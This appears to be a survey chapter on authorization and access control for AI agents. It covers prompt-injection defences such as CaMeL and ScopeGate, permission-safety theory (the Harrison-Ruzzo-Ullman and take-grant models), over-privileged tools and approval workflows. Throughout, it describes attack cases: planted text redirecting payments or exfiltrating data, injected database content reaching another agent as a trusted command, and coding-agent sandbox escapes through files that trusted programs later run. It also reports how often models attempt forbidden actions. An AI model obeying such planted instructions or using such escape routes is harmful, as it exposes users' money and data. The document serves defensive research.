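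Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP makes this decision by checking where the name came from. Before each tool call, it checks, among other things, that the agent has declared a permitted purpose and holds any prerequisite permissions. It also refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. A recipient the user mentioned is acceptable even if it also appears in an email. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others succeeded because the policy's author had left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. Suresh and Gao have not yet tested the defence against attackers who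 adapt to it, and such attackers may succeed even with GPT-5.4.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks where data came from throughout a task. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it extends his earlier proposal for an agent with two models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request, without access to the emails or web pages involved. A quarantined model processes those but can't call tools. An instruction planted in that content therefore can't add a step to the plan.

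It can still corrupt the data that a step uses. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. An attacker who wrote the email could supply a different address. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so it can trace the address to the email. A policy might let the program fetch any email but require the user's approval to send to an untrusted address.

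In CaMeL, the tags on these values are called capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it. They aren't capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense, because holding one doesn't let a program do anything. But they provide a basis for refusing a payment even when the agent is authorized to make payments, which the seL4 design lacks.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the benchmark's sixteen banking tasks and found that it completed far fewer with its policies switched on. With the policies off, it completed 67% of tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5, and at most about one attack in a hundred succeeded. With them on, no attack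 succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks with either model. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, but Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from the workplace-chat tasks, where CaMeL with its policies on completed seven of 21.

Most of the protection came from planning before reading. The policies stopped the last few attacks but had major drawbacks. Garby and colleagues calculate that in two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack requires a tool call or file that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. In the remaining third, the plan already contains the steps an attacker would want, so only a check on the data can help.

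The check has to be complete, and CaMeL's had gaps. Its tracking could miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step, and it did not cover the loop that retried failed plans. Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove its tracking sound. Their agent, Randori, can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable during planning, before it has read anything. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models.

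Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a text file specifies and an attacker has replaced the file. CaMeL's developers found this case in their own evaluation and excluded it from the threats they meant to cover. The user has delegated the choice of recipient to the file, much as the cook in Siu and colleagues' example left some choices to a recipe website. Tracking can show that the recipient came from the file, but the user asked for that. Randori blocked the attack when it could no longer mark data as acceptable, but it then also failed the legitimate version of the task.

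### Keeping permissions apart

Another way to deal with a model's choices is to let it hold two permissions but prevent it from combining them. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. Capabilities are variables in these programs, and the compiler works out which of them each piece of code can use. Secret files arrive in a wrapper, and only code that holds no capabilities can work on the contents. The agent can have both a secret file and a network connection, but the compiler rejects any program that would send the file over the connection. A separate, trusted model can summarise the secret, and the summary stays wrapped until the user sees it.

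No secret reached the output in 131 trials with either of two models. In eleven of these trials, a malicious user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them in two of the eleven and MiniMax M2.5 in eight. Writing programs instead of making normal tool calls did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary work. Three models did slightly better on a customer-service benchmark, and the score of the one model Odersky and colleagues tested on software repairs dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

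This seems to impose a much smaller burden than CaMeL's policies, but its guarantee is narrower, covering only leaks of data that someone has marked as secret. Most tasks involving such data don't require the agent to act on a stranger's instructions. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, its usefulness was in roughly the same range as CaMeL's. The guarantee also lapses when the agent starts an outside program, because the compiler hasn't checked that program's code.

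Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a payment function has a clear meaning, whereas a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a hostile website. A policy therefore has little basis for allowing or blocking a click, and the planning model can't look at the screen without being exposed to any malicious content on it. Their version of CaMeL plans for many possible screens in advance and keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but a misleading image can make the agent follow the wrong branch of it. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic.

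Splitting the work among several agents creates another weakness, even if each runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queries a database, a second coordinates and a third sends messages. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted and never showed them to its planning model. It then included a summary of them in its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent's planning model as a trusted command, and the agent sent private data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, any system with this structure and an untrusted source has the same weakness.

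Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that a value keeps its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to another. On a benchmark they adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels. The separate channels lower the average only slightly further and make the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss is smaller with stronger models. They matter because they close a route that an attacker could otherwise target deliberately.

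## Whether permitted steps can add up to forbidden access

The access matrix and the formal condition for a confused deputy both describe permissions at one moment, but permissions change as users share files, administrators assign roles, and agents start sub-agents and give them tools. Someone who has checked each change may still not know whether a long series of them could lead to forbidden access. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) states this question mathematically and proves that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

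### The safety question

Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that change it. A command checks the matrix for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations. These operations can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (a user or running program) or an object (such as a file).

In the simplest example, anyone may create a file and become its owner, and the owner may give anyone else the right to read, write or execute it. Sam creates a file named Data and gives Joe the right to read it. Joe can't pass this right on, because the command for doing so requires ownership.

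A command "leaks" a right *r* if it enters *r* into a cell of the matrix that did not contain it. Write Q₀ ⊢* Q if some sequence of commands turns the matrix Q₀ into Q. Then Q₀ is unsafe for *r* if there is a Q such that

Q₀ ⊢* Q and some command leaks *r* from Q.

By this definition a leak isn't necessarily bad, and even Sam giving Joe a right counts as one. To get a useful answer, Harrison and colleagues suggest adding the right that Sam plans to give, deleting Sam and anyone else he trusts not to pass it on, and then asking whether the right can still spread. The question can also be limited to one file. For example, with Sam deleted, nobody can spread the right to read Data, because no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file.

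### Why no algorithm answers it in general

The proof uses Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that a permission system can imitate any Turing machine.

Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for a particular state and symbol, deletes them and enters new ones. When the machine moves past the part of the tape it has used, a command creates another subject.

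At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine's computation exactly. The right representing the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every permission system would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The computing power comes from combining commands, which contain no loops or calculations of their own, and from creating subjects without limit.

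The theorem still allows proofs that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous, and a standard test works for most languages in use. Harrison and colleagues looked for a similarly useful class of permission systems but did not find one.

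Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman did find an algorithm that decides whether a right can leak in systems where every command performs only one operation. Few real systems qualify, because even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof for this case in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The original proof had assumed that deleting rights could never help to cause a leak, but deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the original definition.

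Forbidding the creation of subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst cases. The finite memory of real computers therefore offers little practical help. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that safety remains undecidable if deletion and destruction are forbidden, so that rights can only accumulate.

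Some realistic designs are much easier to analyse. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who gets access to their resources. They give an algorithm for deciding safety in Graham and Denning's well-known scheme of this kind, and its running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

### The take-grant model

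Jones, Lipton and Snyder observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection operations can interact in extremely complex ways, so they studied one particular set of rules. These rules became the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder developed further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

The model represents permissions as a graph. Each subject or object is a node, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of the possible rights are special, *t* for "take" and *g* for "grant". Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules by which a subject *x* can change the graph:

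- Take: if *x* has *t* over *y*, it can copy for itself any right that *y* has over a third node.
- Grant: if *x* has *g* over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has over a third node.
- Create: *x* can create a new node and hold any rights it likes over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up any of its rights over another node.

Snyder illustrates the rules with three nodes, *a*, *b* and *c*, of which *a* and *c* are subjects. One arrow, labelled *g*, runs from *a* to *c*, and another, also labelled *g*, runs from *c* to *b*. So *a* can give rights to *c*, and *c* can give rights to *b*. Can *a* obtain *g* over *b*? It can't take the right from *c*, because it doesn't have *t* over *c*, and *c* can't grant the right directly, because it has no arrow to *a*. But four permitted steps are enough:

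| Step | What happens | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* creates a node *d* | *a* to *d*, with *t* and *g* |
| 2 | *a* grants *c* the right *g* over *d* | *c* to *d*, with *g* |
| 3 | *c* grants *d* the right *g* over *b* | *d* to *b*, with *g* |
| 4 | *a* takes the right *g* over *b* from *d* | *a* to *b*, with *g* |

*c* can put rights into the new node, and *a* can take them out. The right has moved from *c* to *a*, against the direction of the original arrow, which let *a* give rights to *c*.

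Similar manoeuvres let a right cross any *t* or *g* arrow between two subjects in either direction. If all the nodes are subjects, *p* can therefore obtain a right over *q* exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Some node *s* already has that right over *q*.
2. A chain of arrows labelled *t* or *g*, pointing in any direction, connects *p* to *s*.

The second condition is necessary because none of the rules can connect two groups of nodes that no such chain already connects. The take and grant rules copy rights only along existing connections, and a new node is connected only to its creator. Creation therefore can't make the problem harder here, though it does in the general model. A program can test the conditions by following arrows outward from *p*. It visits each node and arrow at most a fixed number of times, so the running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

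Direction matters again when some nodes are objects, such as files, which can't apply rules. If *c* were an object, *a* could put rights into it but never get any out. Snyder handles this by dividing the graph into "islands" of connected subjects. Rights can cross from one island to another only over "bridges", which are paths that run through objects and whose arrows follow certain patterns. This test also runs in linear time.

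The test assumes that everyone cooperates, as *c* did in step 3. Snyder therefore defines theft, in which *p* obtains a right without any of the right's original holders granting it to anyone. The holders may still take part in other steps, perhaps because someone has tricked them. In the example, *a* can't steal the right, because only *c* has it and nobody can take from *c*. Snyder also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread, which here is two.

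### Applying the theory to agents

Both models consider every sequence of permitted steps, whatever the subjects intend. The take-grant test can therefore show what an agent's permissions allow without an analyst having to predict what the language model will do. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent interactions, overlooks this advantage when it argues that static access control fails because predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem.

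The same distinction limits a result in Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which proves that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will ever run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs another program first and starts the dangerous one only if the first finishes. The agent is unpredictable because of its own computations, which Harrison and colleagues deliberately left out of their model. A sandbox that blocks the network blocks it whichever program the agent runs. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. This result matters more for permissions because administrators usually review them one agent at a time.

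*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) starts from the 1976 safety question and looks for such combinations. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate, provided the possible impact exceeds a threshold set by the security team. Parisel then examines what the connected agents could do with their combined permissions. Communication is treated as two-way because a sub-agent's reply can influence the agent that called it. The take-grant example supports this caution, although in that example a right, rather than an influence, travelled against the arrow. Parisel presents the method as a way to screen for risk. A path in the graph doesn't prove that anyone could gain access through it.

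*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to one session of a commercial coding agent. The agent listed its tools and classified their effects. One tool could start another agent with the same tools, but blocking it would not have reduced the range of possible effects, because the first agent could already produce them all. Another kind of tool could schedule the agent to act later, so inspecting an idle session would miss any actions it had scheduled. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single reading of that session's tool descriptions.

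Another way to apply the theory is to restrict the system until the question becomes manageable. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that if every handover can only narrow a grant, and the system checks every effect against the grant, no chain of handovers can produce an effect that the original grant excluded. *L3M* (2026), an agent harness with verified guarantees, enforces a rule of this kind. A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself. Such rules limit which kinds of effects agents can produce, but not necessarily how many. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents each allowed to make one purchase will make two.

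Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, cite the undecidability result as a reason to cover only registered types of resource. Their system quarantines any account, credential or agent that an agent acquires until it has checked what the new resource would make possible in combination with everything already held. A policy can, for instance, let an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. The two older models can't express such a condition directly because their rules can check for the presence of rights but not their absence. In tests, the system accepted all 20 acceptable sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang specified these cases themselves, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle resources or tricks they did not anticipate.

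### When the rules are not fixed

The 1976 models assume that the analyst has a complete list of rules, which an agent's tools may not provide. Wei and Xiong note that a tool can change its behaviour while its interface stays the same, so permission to call it may come to allow different effects. In take-grant terms, such an update could amount to a fifth rule that connects groups of nodes the original four kept apart, so an earlier finding of safety would no longer hold. Wei and Xiong want signed descriptions of each tool's effects, renewed with every version, but acknowledge that their model can't guarantee the descriptions are accurate.

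Harrison and colleagues did not discuss approvers who can be persuaded, but their method seems to leave only two ways to represent one. The analyst can treat the approver as reliable and leave it out of the analysis, which ignores the chance of a mistaken approval, or can assume that the approver will agree to anything. The second choice is safe but pessimistic, because it counts everything the approver could grant as within the agent's reach. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* takes the pessimistic view, stating that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary", and recommends enforcing limits in the harness and the network.

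Replacing the approver with fixed rules also has a drawback. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that approves an agent's plan only when it finds a mechanically checkable proof that the plan is safe. The paper proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe plan without also approving an unsafe one. In one example, a plan is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A gatekeeper can avoid approving unsafe plans by rejecting any it can't prove safe, but it will then reject some safe ones.

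Even with fixed rules and a complete analysis, the safety question covers only how rights move. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, so an agent can escalate by using a right it has held from the start. They concede that only an oracle knows this set, which is often unavailable in advance. In the billing case at Anthropic, a safety analysis could have shown that the agent could create an administrator, but not that the request called for a much smaller role.

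## Registered tools: access to a tool and permission for a particular call

Software can compare an action with the request behind it only once the action is fully specified, which for most agents first happens at the tool call. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should check permissions then, for every action, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Most agent software makes an earlier and coarser decision, called tool exposure, about which tools an agent can call at all. Per-call authorization means deciding whether to allow one particular call with its actual arguments.

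### From registration to effect

Suppose an online shop has a support agent, and one of the agent's tools changes the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the standard's specification, describes how a call proceeds:

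1. The tool server publishes a definition of the tool, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema that lists the arguments and their types.
2. The harness requests the list of available tools and gives the definitions to the model.
3. The model writes a call that names the tool and fills in the arguments, here an account number.
4. Software checks the call against the schema and returns an error if, say, an argument is missing.
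5. The server runs the function, and the shop's earnings start going to the new account.
6. The harness shows the model the result, or an error message that may help it correct the call and try again.

Tool exposure happens when the server and the harness draw up the list of tools. The server may include only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, and the harness may hide some of those from the model. The format check would accept a thief's account number, because the schema can only require that the number be text. This check is easy to mistake for a permission check because it examines the arguments. Per-call authorization would have to come after the format check and before the function runs, when the software has the new account number but the earnings still go to the old account.

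The specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves their design open. It gives more detail on handles, which are identifiers that later calls use to refer to something a tool created earlier, such as a shopping basket. A handle is "a name, not a capability", so a server that identifies its callers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

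Tool descriptions are a weak basis for any of these decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does. A remotely hosted tool can also change after someone approves it, so Anthropic advises trying unfamiliar ones on fake data first.

### What three frameworks check by default

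Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the tool list and the code that runs calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three frameworks in June 2026: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit used fixed versions of the public source code to trace what happens after the model writes a call. All three frameworks control which tools are exposed to the model, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating". But by default, none has a fixed rule that checks the actual argument values before the tool takes effect and refuses the call unless they are permitted.

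LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach a function that observes each call, but its return value can't reliably block the call. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model without raising a security alert. The Stripe toolkit has two coarse limits: a list of permitted actions and the restrictions on the shop's Stripe key. Within these limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies. Stripe's servers may check more, but the audit covered only the public code.

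Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call to change a mock shop's payout account to an attacker's, and the framework executed it. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same outcome.

Mellafe Zuvic rightly presents this as a narrower finding than a security flaw. The frameworks leave the check to the developer, who has to supply the details because each shop trusts different accounts. The defaults are still open to criticism, since a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until somebody has supplied a list of accounts. If the developer adds nothing, the agent redirects the earnings to any account the model names. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the usual substitutes as the model's training and improvised input checks, neither of which enforces a stated policy.

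*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is an independent study that also covers LangGraph, but it examines how agents pass authority to one another, so it doesn't replicate the result. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the audit.

The missing check matters because models do attempt unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models of the kind suited to high-volume work attempted the action at a rate of 60.3%, and fifteen flagship models at a rate of 18.9%. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini tried every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, while some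 flagship models had high rates. The wording of the planted text also mattered. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 46% when it seemed to belong to the task.

One person wrote the test cases, and the averages have no confidence intervals. The grouping by price is Mellafe Zuvic's guess at what companies deploy. Other tests give lower rates for strong models. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which still matters for a tool that moves money. The rate was 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

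### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a check that sits between the model and the tools. It applies five rules in order and does not use a language model to make the decision.

1. Scope: the tool must appear in the operator's policy. This excludes tools that the model has discovered for itself.
2. Authorization: every restricted argument must have a value on an approved list. The shop's own account passes, and any other account fails. This is the stage the frameworks lack.
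3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the application must supply a key that identifies the request, so that a repeated call doesn't take effect twice.
5. Default deny: the call runs only if it has passed every other stage, and an error in the check itself counts as a refusal.

When Mellafe Zuvic sent the prepared call through ScopeGate, it failed the authorization stage and the payout account stayed the same. The protection depends on the model having no way to write to the approved list, so that planted text can change the account number in the model's call but not the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy derived from a model's output, even one that a model drafted long before the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a less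 strict design, Progent, in which a language model drafts and updates the rules, ordinary software enforces them, and any expansion of the agent's privileges needs approval. This saves people work but gives an attacker another model to influence.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed test calls, which included altered names, wrong data types and extreme amounts. In an adaptive test of 40 rounds, an attacking model, GLM-5.2, received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. The fixed tests had earlier exposed a flaw in a prototype, which checked only whether an amount exceeded the ceiling and so accepted one that wasn't a proper number. The rule requiring finite numbers fixed this.

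These results are good evidence that the code does what its author intended. They are weaker evidence of how well the approach would work in a company, because looking up an account number on a list is the easy part. A check can also fail by refusing too much, and the trials with native tool calling included only ten harmless calls. ScopeGate accepted all ten, but even if they had been a random sample of ordinary traffic, it could still refuse a quarter of legitimate requests.

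People also have to write the policy. This takes a minute for a shop with one bank account. But if an agent pays new suppliers or writes to new customers, somebody has to keep extending the list, and each time they must again decide whether to trust a name that came from an invoice. ScopeGate's policy also stays the same throughout a conversation. As *SkillScope* (2026) observes, the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, but a fixed list allows or blocks it in both cases. A ceiling on each refund also doesn't limit the total of many refunds. Surapani and colleagues name limiting the combined effect of separate actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

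### An approved address approves every function behind it

Network rules can have the same gap. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service, the request went through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and blocks forbidden destinations. The proxy allowed the request because Anthropic's address was on its approved list, but it didn't check whose account key the request carried. The address corresponds to an exposed tool, and the key to an unchecked argument.

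Anthropic concluded from the case that "every function reachable through any domain on an allowlist is now an attack surface". An address that is safe to download from may also accept uploads under any account. In a similar case, agents left messages for one another on OpenAI's package service.

The fix was to require the session's own token, which is a form of per-call authorization. A second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, checks each request for the token and also blocks requests that would make the service fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic placed this proxy in the virtual machine because the information about which token the machine received exists only there. Anthropic's servers could not have distinguished the attacker's key from the session's token, because both were valid and requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's.

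Anthropic notes that its custom proxy failed, while standard components such as the virtual machine software did not. The fix covers only one service. For every other approved address, someone has to find out what the service lets a caller do and whether the proxy can distinguish acceptable uses from the rest. An operator who approves dozens of addresses is unlikely to do this for each one.

### Files that a trusted program acts on later

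A permitted call may also do damage later, through a different program. Coding agents can usually write anywhere in the user's project folder, and the sandbox protects the rest of the computer. But the code editor and other programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some project files contain settings that tell them what to run. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published by the firm Pillar Security in July, showed how an agent can exploit this. The agent writes a file it is allowed to write, and a trusted program later acts on the file with permissions the agent lacks. The trusted program is a confused deputy, although it receives no request in the usual sense.

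Cohen and colleagues found seven ways to get past the boundaries of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Several depended on such files. Others involved a rule that approved commands by name without checking their arguments, a powerful background service that the agent could reach, and a sandbox that permitted everything its designers hadn't thought to block. The approved command is a smaller example of the framework gap. Its name suggested that it only read data, but it could write data when given certain arguments.

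The table combines Pillar's account with the details in Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*.

| What the product trusted | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings that trigger commands | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Version-control data in the project folder | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
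| A command approved by name | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for the researchers |
| A background service with broad access | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called the report informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
| Task settings that the editor runs | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity; no fix listed |
| Any system feature not on a blocked list | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity; no fix listed |

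Pillar's summary and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* list the background service problem as fixed, but Miner reports a fix only for Cursor. Google rated the two Antigravity findings lower because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither, and counters that trusting such a project is the everyday risk these agents introduce. That seems right, since developers often download unfamiliar code and use agents to read it.

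A check on each write wouldn't easily solve the problem. The file's name and contents would be available, but judging the effect also requires knowing which programs read the file and what they do with it. The list of such programs keeps growing. In one of the Cursor findings, the editor applied a settings file designed for another company's product. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes anything that triggers automatic execution, running the outside programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and recording which files an agent wrote. Pillar sells software that does this kind of recording, but the other two measures don't require it.

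### How much tools ask for and how much they need

If nothing checks individual calls, the credential behind a tool sets the limit on what the agent can do, and that limit is often broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. With that token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

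*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures excess access in 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. It compares the level of access specified in each server's setup instructions (reading, writing or administration) with the level needed for the operations in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers specified complete control of the database, although 31 of these servers only read and added records. The comparison leaves out queries that a server receives while running, so some servers, such as those that accept any query the model writes, may need more access than their code suggests.

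The database can't correct for this excess because it checks the credential, not the program using it. It therefore treats a reporting tool with an administrator's credential as an administrator. In a demonstration, hostile text led such a tool to delete a table of users' details, and the database logged the deletion as an ordinary administrative operation.

MAP, the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, checks each operation as it leaves the tool server's process. The operator assigns every process *p* a ceiling P(*p*) on the scale read < write < administer, and a classifier works out the level C(*m*) that an operation *m* requires. The operation goes ahead only if

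C(*m*) ≤ P(*p*).

This stopped the deletion and added an average of 28 microseconds to each query. Like the other checks, it is limited by its vocabulary, so a process with permission to read can read any table that its credential allows.

In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) judged that 50 of 62 ordinary cloud applications that connect to Google accounts (81%) also requested more access to data than they needed. Two researchers inferred each application's needs from its description, so some of the judgments may be wrong. The figure for databases is similar, but probably by coincidence, because the methods were so different. Li and colleagues blame the providers for much of this. For example, a travel application that needs only flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email, because Google offers no narrower permission that would work.

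The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can produce the same result in a different way. Under them, an agent's software should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server doesn't specify which those are, the software should request every permission on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, so the outcome depends on whether the server's developer kept it short.

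Agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, show the opposite error: they often declare less than they can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A skill's author can list tools in a permission field, but the list only spares the user confirmation prompts for those tools and doesn't restrict what the skill can use. Of the 6,061 skills with readable settings, 770 listed anything, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Phone and browser applications tend to ask for too much because they can't use what they haven't requested, but a skill can use whatever the agent's session already allows, so its author has little reason to list it. Pandey and colleagues used language models to judge what each skill could do and have not released their scoring rules, so others can't fully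 check the figures.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that, when given a choice of tools, most of the eleven models tested sometimes chose a more powerful one than the task required, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. The study recommends these labels as a low-overhead addition to enforced limits, not a replacement.

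All these measurements assume that a task has a definite smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3.2% of those built from Google's tables had several minimal sets, so no single smallest one. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the shares may differ in real use.

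Reading the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, for example, requires one of two permissions. The first covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The second is Google's read-only option, but it covers 565 operations in 27 services. Which permission is more limited depends on whether one worries more about damage or disclosure. When six leading models had to choose among such options, they picked a minimal set 99% of the time. In 22% of cases, though, another option was at least as good by all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of services reached and the number of operations that change data. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

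## Approval workflows: what people and automated reviewers let through

In many agent products, the user or a second language model decides whether to allow a risky action. Each approval grants permission, so approving the wrong request gives the agent access it should not have.

### From request to permission

Products differ in what triggers a request. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code still asks before most actions beyond reading files, as it did at launch. OpenAI's Codex asks when it needs to cross the boundary of its sandbox. The usual occasions listed in OpenAI's *Auto-review* include a command that must run outside the sandbox, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the permitted folders and a visit to a new website. Actions the sandbox already permits go ahead without a request, so no approver sees them.

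The harness then pauses the action and describes it to the approver, but the description may lack detail. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, uses a conventional screen as its baseline, one that omits the action's arguments, the applicable policy and the agent's earlier actions. A prompt that shows a full shell command provides more information, but only to someone who can read shell commands.

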